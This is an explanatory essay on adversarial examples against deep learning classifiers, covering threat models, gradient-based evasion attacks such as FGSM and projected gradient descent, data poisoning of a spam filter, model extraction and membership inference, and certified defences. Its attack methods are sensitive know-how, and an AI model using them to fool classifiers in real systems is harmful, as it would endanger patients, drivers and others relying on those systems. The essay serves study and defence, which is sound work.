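# Adversarial examples as a security threat to mission-critical deep learning systems

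## What an adversarial example is and how a threat model describes the attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, while the input's true meaning or function stays the same. The standard illustration uses a deep neural network, a model made of many layers of simple numerical units that training adjusts to fit examples. The network labels a photograph correctly. An attacker then changes the pixel values by amounts people can hardly see, and the network labels the new picture an ostrich. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) obtained this result with AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the day, and named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

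Adversarial examples are a security problem as well as a machine learning problem because organisations use deep neural networks in mission-critical systems, meaning those whose failure can cause injury, a security breach or the loss of an essential service. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett et al., 2021) lists cyber security, autonomous vehicle control and health care among the fields concerned. An evasion attack feeds adversarial examples to a trained model without interfering with its training. Its danger depends on who could carry it out and under what conditions.

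### The formal definition

Write x for the original input, y for its correct label and C for the classifier, the function that turns an input into a label. Write δ for the change the attacker makes and Δ for the set of changes the attacker may choose from. The attacker looks for

δ in Δ such that C(x + δ) ≠ y.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label y* in advance and needs C(x + δ) = y* (*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). Zhou, Liu and colleagues write in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) that targeted attacks generally succeed less often.

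The formula implicitly assumes that y is still the correct label for x + δ. If Δ allows the attacker to redraw a handwritten 3 as a 7, a model that classifies the result as a 7 is correct. Δ must therefore exclude such changes, and researchers have used several kinds of set to do this.

The most common set of allowed changes limits each pixel i to |δᵢ| ≤ ε, where ε, the perturbation budget, is the largest change allowed. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, a pixel with the value 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128, and all pixels may change at once. This is a bound on the ℓ∞ norm. Other sets limit the total change, measured as either the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm) or the square root of the sum of their squares (the ℓ2 norm). The attacker can then make a few large changes or many small ones. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona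 and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) limits the attacker to a total change of 5,000 grey levels across a digit image of 784 pixels.

In a patch attack, δ must be zero outside a limited region, but the attacker may make any change inside it, as with a sticker on an object. For documents and programs, the natural rule is that the file must keep working. Biggio and colleagues attacked PDF malware detectors that counted how often certain keywords occur in a file. Removing an embedded object tends to corrupt a PDF, while adding one is easy, so the attacker could only raise the counts (δᵢ ≥ 0), by at most ε in total.

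Finding δ is a search problem. The attacker can use the loss function L from training, whose value grows as the model's answer gets worse, and try to make L(x + δ, y) as large as possible with δ inside Δ. Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the smallest δ, in the ℓ2 norm, that yields a chosen wrong label while all pixel values stay in their valid range. Both searches usually find only an approximate solution, which affects measurements of robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when someone attacks each of them within a stated budget. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that a weak search misses errors and so makes the model look more robust than it is.

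The search matters because random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues made a small network misclassify every image with changes of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise about 16 times stronger made the digits hard for people to read, yet a network still classified 51 percent of them correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that such small directed changes suffice mainly because networks respond linearly to their inputs.

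### From spam filters to neural networks

Attacks of this kind predate the term "adversarial example". *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces the first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied how to get past spam filters. Lowd and Meek followed soon afterwards. The filters were linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word in a message and compare the sum with a threshold. A spammer could misspell the words that counted against the message and add words typical of legitimate mail, and the recipient could still read the advertisement. In 2005 spammers moved their text into attached images. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that reads text in images. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, much like the distorted lettering that websites use to block bots.

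The PDF study by Biggio and colleagues extended this tradition with a general method that also worked on neural networks. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and held the false alarm rate at 0.5 percent. A linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, let almost all the malicious files through after the attacker added 5 to 10 keywords. The experiment changed only keyword counts, but Biggio and colleagues argued that the matching edits to a real file would be simple, since the PDF format lets anyone append a new version to an existing document.

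Szegedy and colleagues were investigating odd properties of neural networks, with no attacker in mind. For every network and every sample they tried, they found an adversarial example that people could hardly tell from the original. Many of these examples also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, at rates from 2 to 87 percent across pairs of digit classifiers. Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers treated this work as the beginning of the field and rediscovered what spam and malware researchers already knew. Spam researchers start with somebody who has something to gain and ask what that person can alter, whereas image researchers start with a small perturbation δ, and this difference still matters.

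### Five questions about the attacker

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can reach, and what the defender does in response. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) justifies the need for one by the ordinary scientific rule that a claim, here that a defence works, must be open to contradiction by experiment. If the claim doesn't specify an attacker, a critic can trivially refute it by assuming one who can replace the whole input, and the people making the claim can dismiss any refutation by saying they never meant to stop that kind of attack.

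The attacker's goal includes whether the error is targeted or untargeted and how confident the model should be in it. Biggio and colleagues note that a defender can easily stop an attack that barely crosses the classifier's decision boundary by moving the threshold a little. A sensible attacker therefore tries to make the model misclassify the input with high confidence.

The attacker's knowledge can range from everything to very little. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. With black-box access, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. Biggio and Roli place gray-box cases in between, where the attacker knows, for instance, the type of model and the features it uses but has neither its training data nor its parameters. This attacker can gather similar data and train their own surrogate model to stand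 in for the target while designing an attack. Using the result on the real target is called a transfer attack. If the attacker can query the target many times, they can also use its outputs to improve an input step by step, which is called a query attack. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a no-box level, where the attacker has no knowledge of the model and no direct access to it.

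An attacker may succeed with only partial knowledge of the target. In the PDF experiment, using a surrogate trained on only 100 files worked nearly as well as having full knowledge of the target, although the attacker knew the features and could use the target to label the files. Biggio and Roli add that a black-box attacker always knows something about the target, such as that an animal classifier was trained on pictures of animals.

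Researchers disagree about how much knowledge to assume. White-box access has become the usual assumption in tests of defences because it permits the strongest attacks, and because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the secret is known. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to query it. Gilmer and colleagues worry about assuming too strong an attacker. A social network, for example, might ban an account after its first forbidden upload, and an attacker with full knowledge and unlimited attempts would then poorly represent the people it faces.

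A threat model describes both the set Δ of changes the attacker may make and the input the attacker starts from. Some attackers must work with a given input, while others can choose whichever suits them. A spammer who only needs to get some advertisement through has an easier task than one who must deliver a particular message.

An attacker's control over the numbers a model receives depends on how the input reaches the model. *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2018) describes this path in a car, where a camera records a traffic sign as an image file, software converts the file into an array of numbers, the model computes probabilities, and the car brakes. An attacker who can write to the file can set each pixel exactly, while one who paints the sign needs a change that still works despite distance, weather and the camera's processing. An attacker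 who can only send queries to an online service controls the input exactly but may have a limited number of attempts.

Finally, a threat model covers the defender's response. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a fixed recipe for adversarial examples, if it ignores the defender's model, produces a recognisable family of inputs, and the defender can train a new model on samples of that family. The advantage shifts to the attacker who studies the defence first and designs an attack against it, called an adaptive attack. Biggio and Roli call security reactive when defenders learn from past attacks, and proactive when they simulate likely attacks before releasing the system. Reactive security can be enough for a spam filter that is updated often, but a system whose first error could injure someone needs proactive security.

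Two hypothetical systems show how the answers fit together. One is a hospital classifier that sorts chest scans into urgent and routine. The other is a roadside camera that reads number plates and alerts the police when a wanted car passes.

| Question | Hospital scan classifier | Roadside camera |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker want? | An intruder wants urgent scans to come out as routine | A driver wants any wrong reading of one plate |
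| What does the attacker know? | All parameters, because the hospital uses a published model | Only that the camera reads plates |
| What can the attacker change? | Every pixel, but only faintly | The surface of the plate, which must still pass a police officer's glance |
| How does the input reach the model? | As a file in the image archive | As a physical scene, at speed and in all weathers |
| Can the defender respond? | A radiologist reads every scan the same day | An operator checks alerts and ignores other cars |

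On these answers, the hospital attack is technically easy but does limited harm, since a doctor catches the mistake within hours. If the hospital saved money by leaving routine scans unread for a month, a patient with a collapsed lung could die, even though the model, the file and the δ were unchanged. For the camera, a change in the last row can hurt the driver. If the operator also looks at every plate the software cannot match to a registered car, a garbled reading draws a person's attention to the driver. The entry on access matters just as much. An intruder needs write access to the hospital archive to use faint pixel changes, and with that access could swap two patients' scans without any machine learning.

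### The harms, and the attacks that resemble evasion

Security engineers sort harms into three classes. An integrity violation makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker. An availability violation keeps legitimate users from getting useful service. A confidentiality violation exposes the model or its data. Xiong and colleagues illustrate the first two with a spam filter, which might let a spam message through or send so many legitimate messages to the spam folder that the filter becomes useless. They illustrate the third with someone who obtains a model's parameters or training data without permission. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide by Japan's AI Safety Institute, links eleven types of attack to the same three classes (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), and official risk frameworks use similar lists.

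Evasion mostly damages integrity. It can also damage availability, for example if pranksters trigger so many false alerts at the roadside camera that the police start to ignore the alerts. Papernot and colleagues remark that availability makes little sense for a model on its own and becomes clear only for the system around it. This is one reason to ask about system-level success, where the whole product misbehaves and not only the model.

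Poisoning happens earlier than evasion. The attacker tampers with the training data, and the trained model then errs on unaltered inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes how Huang and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores messages word by word. After training on their attack messages, the filter gave every word in the attackers' dictionary a higher spam score, so ordinary mail began to look like spam.

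Three further attacks target confidentiality. Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its answers to queries. For example, a competitor could send the hospital's classifier thousands of scans, record the answers and train a rival product on them. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. An insurer who holds a customer's scan might test whether a model trained only on cancer patients responds to it as it does to its training scans, and a positive result would reveal a diagnosis. Model inversion means reconstructing recognisable training data from a trained model, as when someone with access to an office's face-recognition system recovers an employee's face. Terminology varies, and a comparison by Kiribuchi and colleagues shows that the American standards body NIST classes model inversion under "reconstruction".

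An attack in one category can help an attack in another. In *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) point out that a query attack produces a set of inputs paired with the target's outputs. The evader normally discards these pairs, but someone who wants to extract the model could buy them or share the cost of the queries.

Differential privacy is the main formal protection for individual training records. It is a guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes what a training procedure outputs. The procedure must involve chance, so that the same data can lead to different models with different probabilities. Take two training sets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and let S be any set of possible results. A training procedure A satisfies the guarantee at level κ if, for every such pair in either order,

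Pr[A(D) in S] ≤ e^κ × Pr[A(D′) in S].

With κ = 0.1 the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most about 1.11, so studying the model can hardly change the insurer's estimate of the odds that a customer's scan was in the data. With κ = 5 the factor can reach 148 and the guarantee is weak. Engineers usually achieve the guarantee by limiting how far any one record can move the parameters during training and by adding random noise to each update, which often reduces accuracy somewhat. The guarantee covers only training records. It does not protect the privacy of a scan that a doctor sends to the finished model, and it does not by itself limit the effect of a change δ to that scan.

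### Gilmer and colleagues' objection to small changes

Most research on defences has assumed that the attacker receives a randomly drawn input, may change it by at most ε in some norm, and wins if the model errs. Gilmer and colleagues found these assumptions in well over fifty papers, many of which cited security as the motivation. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, but found no compelling example.

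Real attackers, in their account, face looser or different constraints. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match must get past software that recognises the broadcast, but the viewers want the stream to succeed and will tolerate cropping or footage filmed from a television screen. People banned from a building can use any disguise that looks like a real, uncovered face, because guards who do not know them have no original to compare it with. Spammers and malware writers build their inputs from scratch around a payload. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera. Subtlety can help some of these attackers, for instance by delaying discovery, but they can succeed without it.

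Several standard examples do badly on this test. To make self-driving cars miss a stop sign, an attacker could compute a delicate pattern that might not work on the actual car, or could knock the sign over. A driver who fears traffic cameras can buy a spray said to overexpose the photograph, which would also stop a human reviewer from reading the plate. An adversarial example that makes the software misread the plate would only send the photograph to a human reviewer. Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches and do not claim to know the systems in detail, but their point still holds because an attacker compares adversarial examples with every easier way to reach the same end.

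They also doubt that ε measures what people notice. Moving a whole image sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, yet it counts as a large change in any of the usual norms. They tested a defence for handwritten digits that nobody had yet broken within its own per-pixel limit. When they altered only the background and left each digit legible, the defended model got every image wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of 6 queries and with no knowledge of the model.

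The crudest attack they consider is the "test set attack", in which the attacker leaves the input unchanged and waits for the model to make a mistake. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this attack, and many made it easier by raising the model's error rate on unmodified inputs.

The objection is stronger against defences than against attacks. If a tiny change to a file defeats a model, an attacker who can write to that file and make larger changes can still use the tiny one. But a hospital or a road authority can learn nothing from a model's resistance to tiny changes about how it will perform against an attacker who ignores the budget. The hospital archive is perhaps the closest example of an attack that needs subtlety, since a radiologist will look at the altered scan. Even there, the image only needs to look like a plausible scan, because the radiologist has never seen the original.

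Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this. He held that research on small changes is useful basic science that may bear on security later. He also believed that the ordinary test set is a poor guide once an attacker is present, because it matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, as well as how many there are. He thought a developer should choose between ordinary accuracy and robustness by estimating how often attackers will turn up. One image classifier with a defence against small changes made fewer errors overall than the undefended version only if at least 7.1 percent of inputs came from attackers who kept to the assumed budget.

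## What theory proves about small perturbations

Few real attackers may keep to a limit on the size of δ, but such a limit is precise enough to support proofs. Researchers have used these limits to explain why tiny changes work so well and to prove, for some models and inputs, that no change below a certain size can succeed.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues begin with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products to get a score. Changing the values by δᵢ changes the score by the sum of wᵢδᵢ. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative:

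δᵢ = ε × sign(wᵢ).

Each value then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score. With n values and weights of average size m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has n = 10,000. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.01, each pixel contributes only 0.0001, but together they shift the score by 1.0. If the attacker instead chose the direction of each pixel's change at random, most of the contributions would cancel. Their sum would have a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, so the typical shift would be a hundred times smaller. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic curve, a shift of 1.0 can take an image from 38 to 62 percent, while a shift of 0.01 moves it by about a quarter of a percentage point.

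Under this formula, whether larger images are easier to attack depends on the weights. Replacing every pixel with four identical copies quadruples n, but weights a quarter of the size give the same scores and leave m × n unchanged.

Deep networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argue, however, that common designs behave almost linearly over short distances, because engineers choose designs that are easy to train. Near x, a straight-line formula then approximates the loss L well. Its slopes form the gradient ∇ₓL(x, y), a list of how fast the loss rises with each input value. The gradient takes the place of the weights, and the attacker chooses

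δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method. It takes one backward pass through the network with white-box access, the same calculation that training uses. The formula is exact for a linear classifier, and with ε at 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent on one that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. At the same ε, a neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6 percent, though people could still read the digits.

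Random noise was as weak in training as it is in attack. Networks that had trained on randomly altered digits still misclassified 86 to 90 percent of the fast gradient sign examples, while adversarial training cut the figure to 17.9 percent. That success was against a one-step attack only. Attacks that take several steps soon overcame this kind of training, as Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) recount in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*

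### Patterns that people cannot see

The linear argument takes the network's weights as given. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a large enough network could represent a function that resists small changes, so the argument does not explain why ordinary training fails to find one. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that attackers exploit faint patterns that help the model predict.

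"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that maps an input to a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average over the data. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks, for each input, the perturbation δ from the allowed set Δ that makes y × f(x + δ) as small as possible. Non-robust features are useful on ordinary inputs, but under attack their average turns negative, so they point to the wrong label. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so it picks up both robust and non-robust ones.

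To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues started with a classifier trained normally on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random, altered the photograph slightly so that the classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3 percent right, compared with 95.3 percent for a model trained on the original data and 10 percent for guessing. What people could see in the training pictures was almost useless for predicting the new labels, so the model must have learned mainly from the slight alterations, and what it learned worked on real photographs.

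In a harsher version, the new label depended on the old one, so that, for example, every dog was labeled a cat. A model that learned the visible shapes would then do badly on the test, but the new model still got 43.7 percent right.

Non-robust features also help explain transfer attacks. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn similar faint patterns, so a change that fools a surrogate model by reversing those patterns often fools the target too. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures and found that those that learned most from them were also the easiest to fool with adversarial examples made for the original classifier. Keeping a model's parameters secret may therefore give a hospital little protection if an attacker can collect similar scans.

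The experiment does not show that all adversarial examples work this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite examples constructed by Preetum Nakkiran that do not transfer and from which a new model cannot learn to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the faint patterns are in general, arguing that truly useful features should be enough by themselves to learn good representations of images. A defender might remove a bug by retraining the model, but a model that gives up a useful pattern may lose accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues prove such a loss in a simple mathematical model, though they also describe data on which robust training finds a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier.

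### A limit on every classifier, for some data

Better training cannot help if the data themselves rule out a robust classifier. Shafahi and colleagues prove that some data do. They treat an image with n values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube, which any classifier divides into one region per label. Choose a class whose region fills at most half the cube. Let U be the highest density that images of this class reach anywhere, with U = 1 if they fill the cube evenly, and draw one of these images at random. With probability at least

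1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε),

the classifier either mislabels the image or gives a different label to some point within ε of it in the ℓ2 norm.

The proof uses the fact that, in high dimensions, if a set fills at least half the cube, the points within a short distance of it fill nearly all of the cube. For a given class, the set is every point that the classifier labels as something else. Images of that class that are safe from attack must lie in the small volume that remains, and few can, because their density is at most U. The result holds for regions of any shape, so no training method can avoid it.

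With U and ε both equal to 1, the probability is at least 99.97 percent. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the longest diagonal of the cube of possible images is 388, so a change of length 1 is tiny.

The guarantee depends heavily on U, however. Real photographs are far from filling the cube, since most of its points look like random static. Suppose the images of a class evenly fill a smaller cube, with each value limited to 90% of its range. U then has almost 6,900 digits, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 50, or 0.13 per value if the attacker spreads the change evenly. The formula is also weak for the usual per-pixel budgets. At 8 brightness levels out of 255, it guarantees nothing even when U is 1.

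*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) makes the same objection to a related bound by Shafahi and colleagues for attacks on a few pixels. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that robust classifiers exist when the data are concentrated strongly enough, although the proof gives no general way to find one. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) states that checking whether natural images meet this condition is generally intractable. As *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) notes, people seem to classify everyday pictures robustly and with few errors, which is some evidence that natural images do meet it. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the relevant geometry from real datasets and concluded that it could not be the only reason existing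 classifiers are vulnerable.

Shafahi and colleagues accept that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images, but they suspect that complex images face a tighter limit than simple ones. When they compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 photographs of 3,072 values, the photographs were far easier to attack, even after adversarial training. They attribute the gap to the greater variety of the photographs, since the number of values was nearly the same. They also consider letting a classifier answer "don't know". The theorem would no longer apply, but an attacker could push images into that category and make the classifier less useful.

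### A certificate from random noise

Other proofs deal with one input at a time. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, and returns the label that f gives most often to the noisy copies.

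Suppose a classifier f labels a share p of the noisy copies of a chest scan "urgent", with p above one half. If an attacker shifts the scan by δ, the noisy copies shift with it, and some may cross into regions that f labels "routine". To prove that most copies are still labeled "urgent", Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible f, which labels a share p of the copies "urgent" around the original scan but as few as possible around the altered one. A standard statistical argument shows that this f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

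Only the noise in the direction of δ then matters, and it follows a one-dimensional normal distribution. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse function. For a share p of the copies to lie on the urgent side, the wall must stand at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original scan. The attacker moves the scan ‖δ‖ closer to the wall, where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the change, and the urgent share falls to

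Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above one half as long as the scan has not reached the wall. No change shorter than

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can therefore alter the vote, and r is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and r is about 1.16. If p falls to 0.9, r shrinks to 0.64. The derivation assumes nothing about f, so it works for a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius follows from the vote shares alone.

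Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound on it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1 percent chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Classifying an image from 100 copies, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds, but g returned no answer for 12 percent of the images. An attacker can raise that share by altering images so that the vote is nearly tied.

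A radius of 1.16 is small for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values, each can change by 1.16/388, or about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness level out of 255. A sticker that changes 1 percent of the values by 0.5 has length √1,505 × 0.5, or about 19, roughly 17 times the certified radius. The certificate would cover a change of 0.5 to at most five values.

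### The best certified results

Researchers measure such defences by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model provably labels correctly under any change within a given radius. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as two leading approaches for ℓ2 changes.

Smoothing has improved mainly because classifiers now handle noise better. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the common method, which uses a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) found that diffusion-based methods still outperform its own on ImageNet but are 9 to 12 times slower.

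In a Lipschitz network, a score can change by at most K for each unit of change in the input. If the score is s away from the point where the label flips, no δ shorter than s/K can flip the label. This guarantee requires no sampling and has no chance of error. Engineers bound K by multiplying the bounds for the separate layers, but the product can be far too large. Ten layers that can each double a change give a bound of 1,024, even if the network never stretches a change that much. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this problem in *LipNeXt* by using layers that never stretch a change, and they trained such networks with up to 2 billion parameters.

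The table compares their results with those of Cohen and colleagues, a newer smoothing method from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), and a diffusion-based one from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). The fourth column converts each radius to brightness levels out of 255, assuming the change is spread evenly across a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture.

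| Source | Images | ℓ2 radius | Levels per value | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.7 | 22.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.14 | 0.1 | 41.2% |
| *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* | ImageNet | 1.5 | 1.0 | 32.7% |
| *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 44.3% |
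| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 0.6 | 81.7% |
| *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* | Handwritten digits | 1.25 | 11 | 92.0% |

Each team measured its own method, so small differences between results mean little. The large difference between digits and photographs is consistent with Shafahi and colleagues' suspicion about complex images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a much bigger advance, 76.1 percent on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, against 29.2 percent for the best earlier method in its comparison. It gets this result by replacing the network with a linear approximation around each image. A proof about the approximation applies to the real network only if it also accounts for the approximation error, so these figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

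On ImageNet, the best result at radius 1.5 leaves two thirds of the images without a correct, certified label. Some of these images may be safe, because the proof is conservative, but an attacker who can choose the starting image will pick from this group.

### The likeness to differential privacy

Smoothing grew out of work on privacy. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, observed that robustness and differential privacy can take the same mathematical form. One bounds the effect of changing an input, and the other bounds the effect of changing a training record:

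Privacy: Pr[A(D) in S] ≤ e^κ × Pr[A(D′) in S], for training sets D and D′ that differ by one record.

Robustness: Pr[F(x) in S] ≤ e^κ × Pr[F(x + δ) in S], for every δ up to a chosen length.

In the second inequality, an image replaces the training set and its pixels replace the records. A classifier F replaces the training procedure A. F contains random noise and gives each label a score between 0 and 1. Lecuyer and colleagues call their defence PixelDP.

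The inequality gives a certificate once each label's score is averaged over the noise. At worst, δ can divide the leading label's average by e^κ and multiply any other label's average by e^κ, so the leading label stays ahead if its average is more than e^2κ times that of every rival. For example, suppose κ is 0.5, which makes e^κ about 1.65, and "urgent" averages 0.75 while "routine" averages 0.20. After the worst allowed change, "urgent" still has at least 0.45 and "routine" has at most 0.33. Lecuyer and colleagues use a slightly looser inequality with a small added term, so a label needs a larger lead.

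PixelDP adds the noise to the image or after an early layer. The amount of noise is proportional to the length of δ it must withstand and to how much the preceding layers can amplify a change. Any further calculation on a differentially private result keeps the guarantee, so the rest of the network can have any design. This allowed Lecuyer and colleagues to certify Inception, a large Google network, on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues later obtained a larger radius from the same kind of noise without using privacy theory. Privacy tools remain in use, for example in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025).

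This similarity does not make a robust model private. PixelDP's noise hides small differences between images at prediction time, but the model's parameters may still reveal whose scans the hospital used for training. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) states that PixelDP does not protect the training data. Private training does not make a model robust either, so a hospital that wants both guarantees must obtain each separately. Only experiments can show whether making a model robust changes how much it leaks about its training data. PixelDP also gives little privacy to a patient who sends a scan, because whoever runs the model receives the scan itself.

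### Attackers and products outside the proofs

A certificate holds only for the changes it specifies. The sticker above lies far outside the radius, and so do most of the crops, disguises and rebuilt files that Gilmer and colleagues describe. Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks do not fit any norm and limit their work to those that do. A larger σ can widen the radius, but it also hides details that the classifier needs. Cohen and colleagues' model for radius 0.5 was 67 percent accurate on unaltered ImageNet pictures, while their model for radius 3 was 44 percent accurate.

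The proofs also cover only the step from an array of numbers to a label. At the roadside camera, the police cannot tell from a bound on the array how much paint a driver can put on the plate without changing the label. In the hospital, an intruder can swap two patients' scans and every certificate will still be valid. Certificates also hold for wrong answers. If the classifier labels a collapsed lung as routine, the proof guarantees that it will label every scan within the radius as routine too.

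## Laboratory attacks on digital inputs

A certificate covers only some images, and only changes smaller than its radius. For other images and larger changes, researchers estimate robustness by attacking the model and counting how often the attacks succeed. Laboratory attacks modify digital files, so the attacker can set every pixel to an exact value. Standard experiments also give the attacker white-box access, which is enough to compute the gradient of the loss.

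### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once, at the original image, and moves every pixel by the full budget ε. If the loss curves along the way, the direction that looked best at the start may be a poor one by the end. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead and computes a new gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it as the yardstick for robustness. For a per-pixel budget, it works as follows:

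1. Start from a random image in which every pixel is within ε of its original value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at this image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and xₜ for the image after t steps,

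xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

For example, if a pixel has the value 120, the budget is 8 and the step is 2, the random start might put the pixel at 117. If the gradient stays positive, the next five steps raise it to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. Another step would raise it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128, the highest value the budget allows. If the gradient instead changes sign at 123 because other pixels have changed, the next step lowers the pixel to 121, a reversal that the one-step method cannot make.

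The search could still get stuck on a low peak of the loss. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many peaks that were far apart but almost equally high. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out an isolated higher peak that the search never finds.

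### Training against the attack

Adversarial training uses the same search for defence. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average of

max L(x + δ, y), over all δ in Δ,

small. The defender thus minimises the worst loss that an attacker can cause within the budget. For each batch of training images, the computer runs projected gradient descent against the current model and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the correct labels. The next batch faces a new attack on the new parameters. A result called Danskin's theorem says that this adjustment also lowers the worst-case loss, provided that the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but in the experiments the worst-case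 loss fell steadily anyway.

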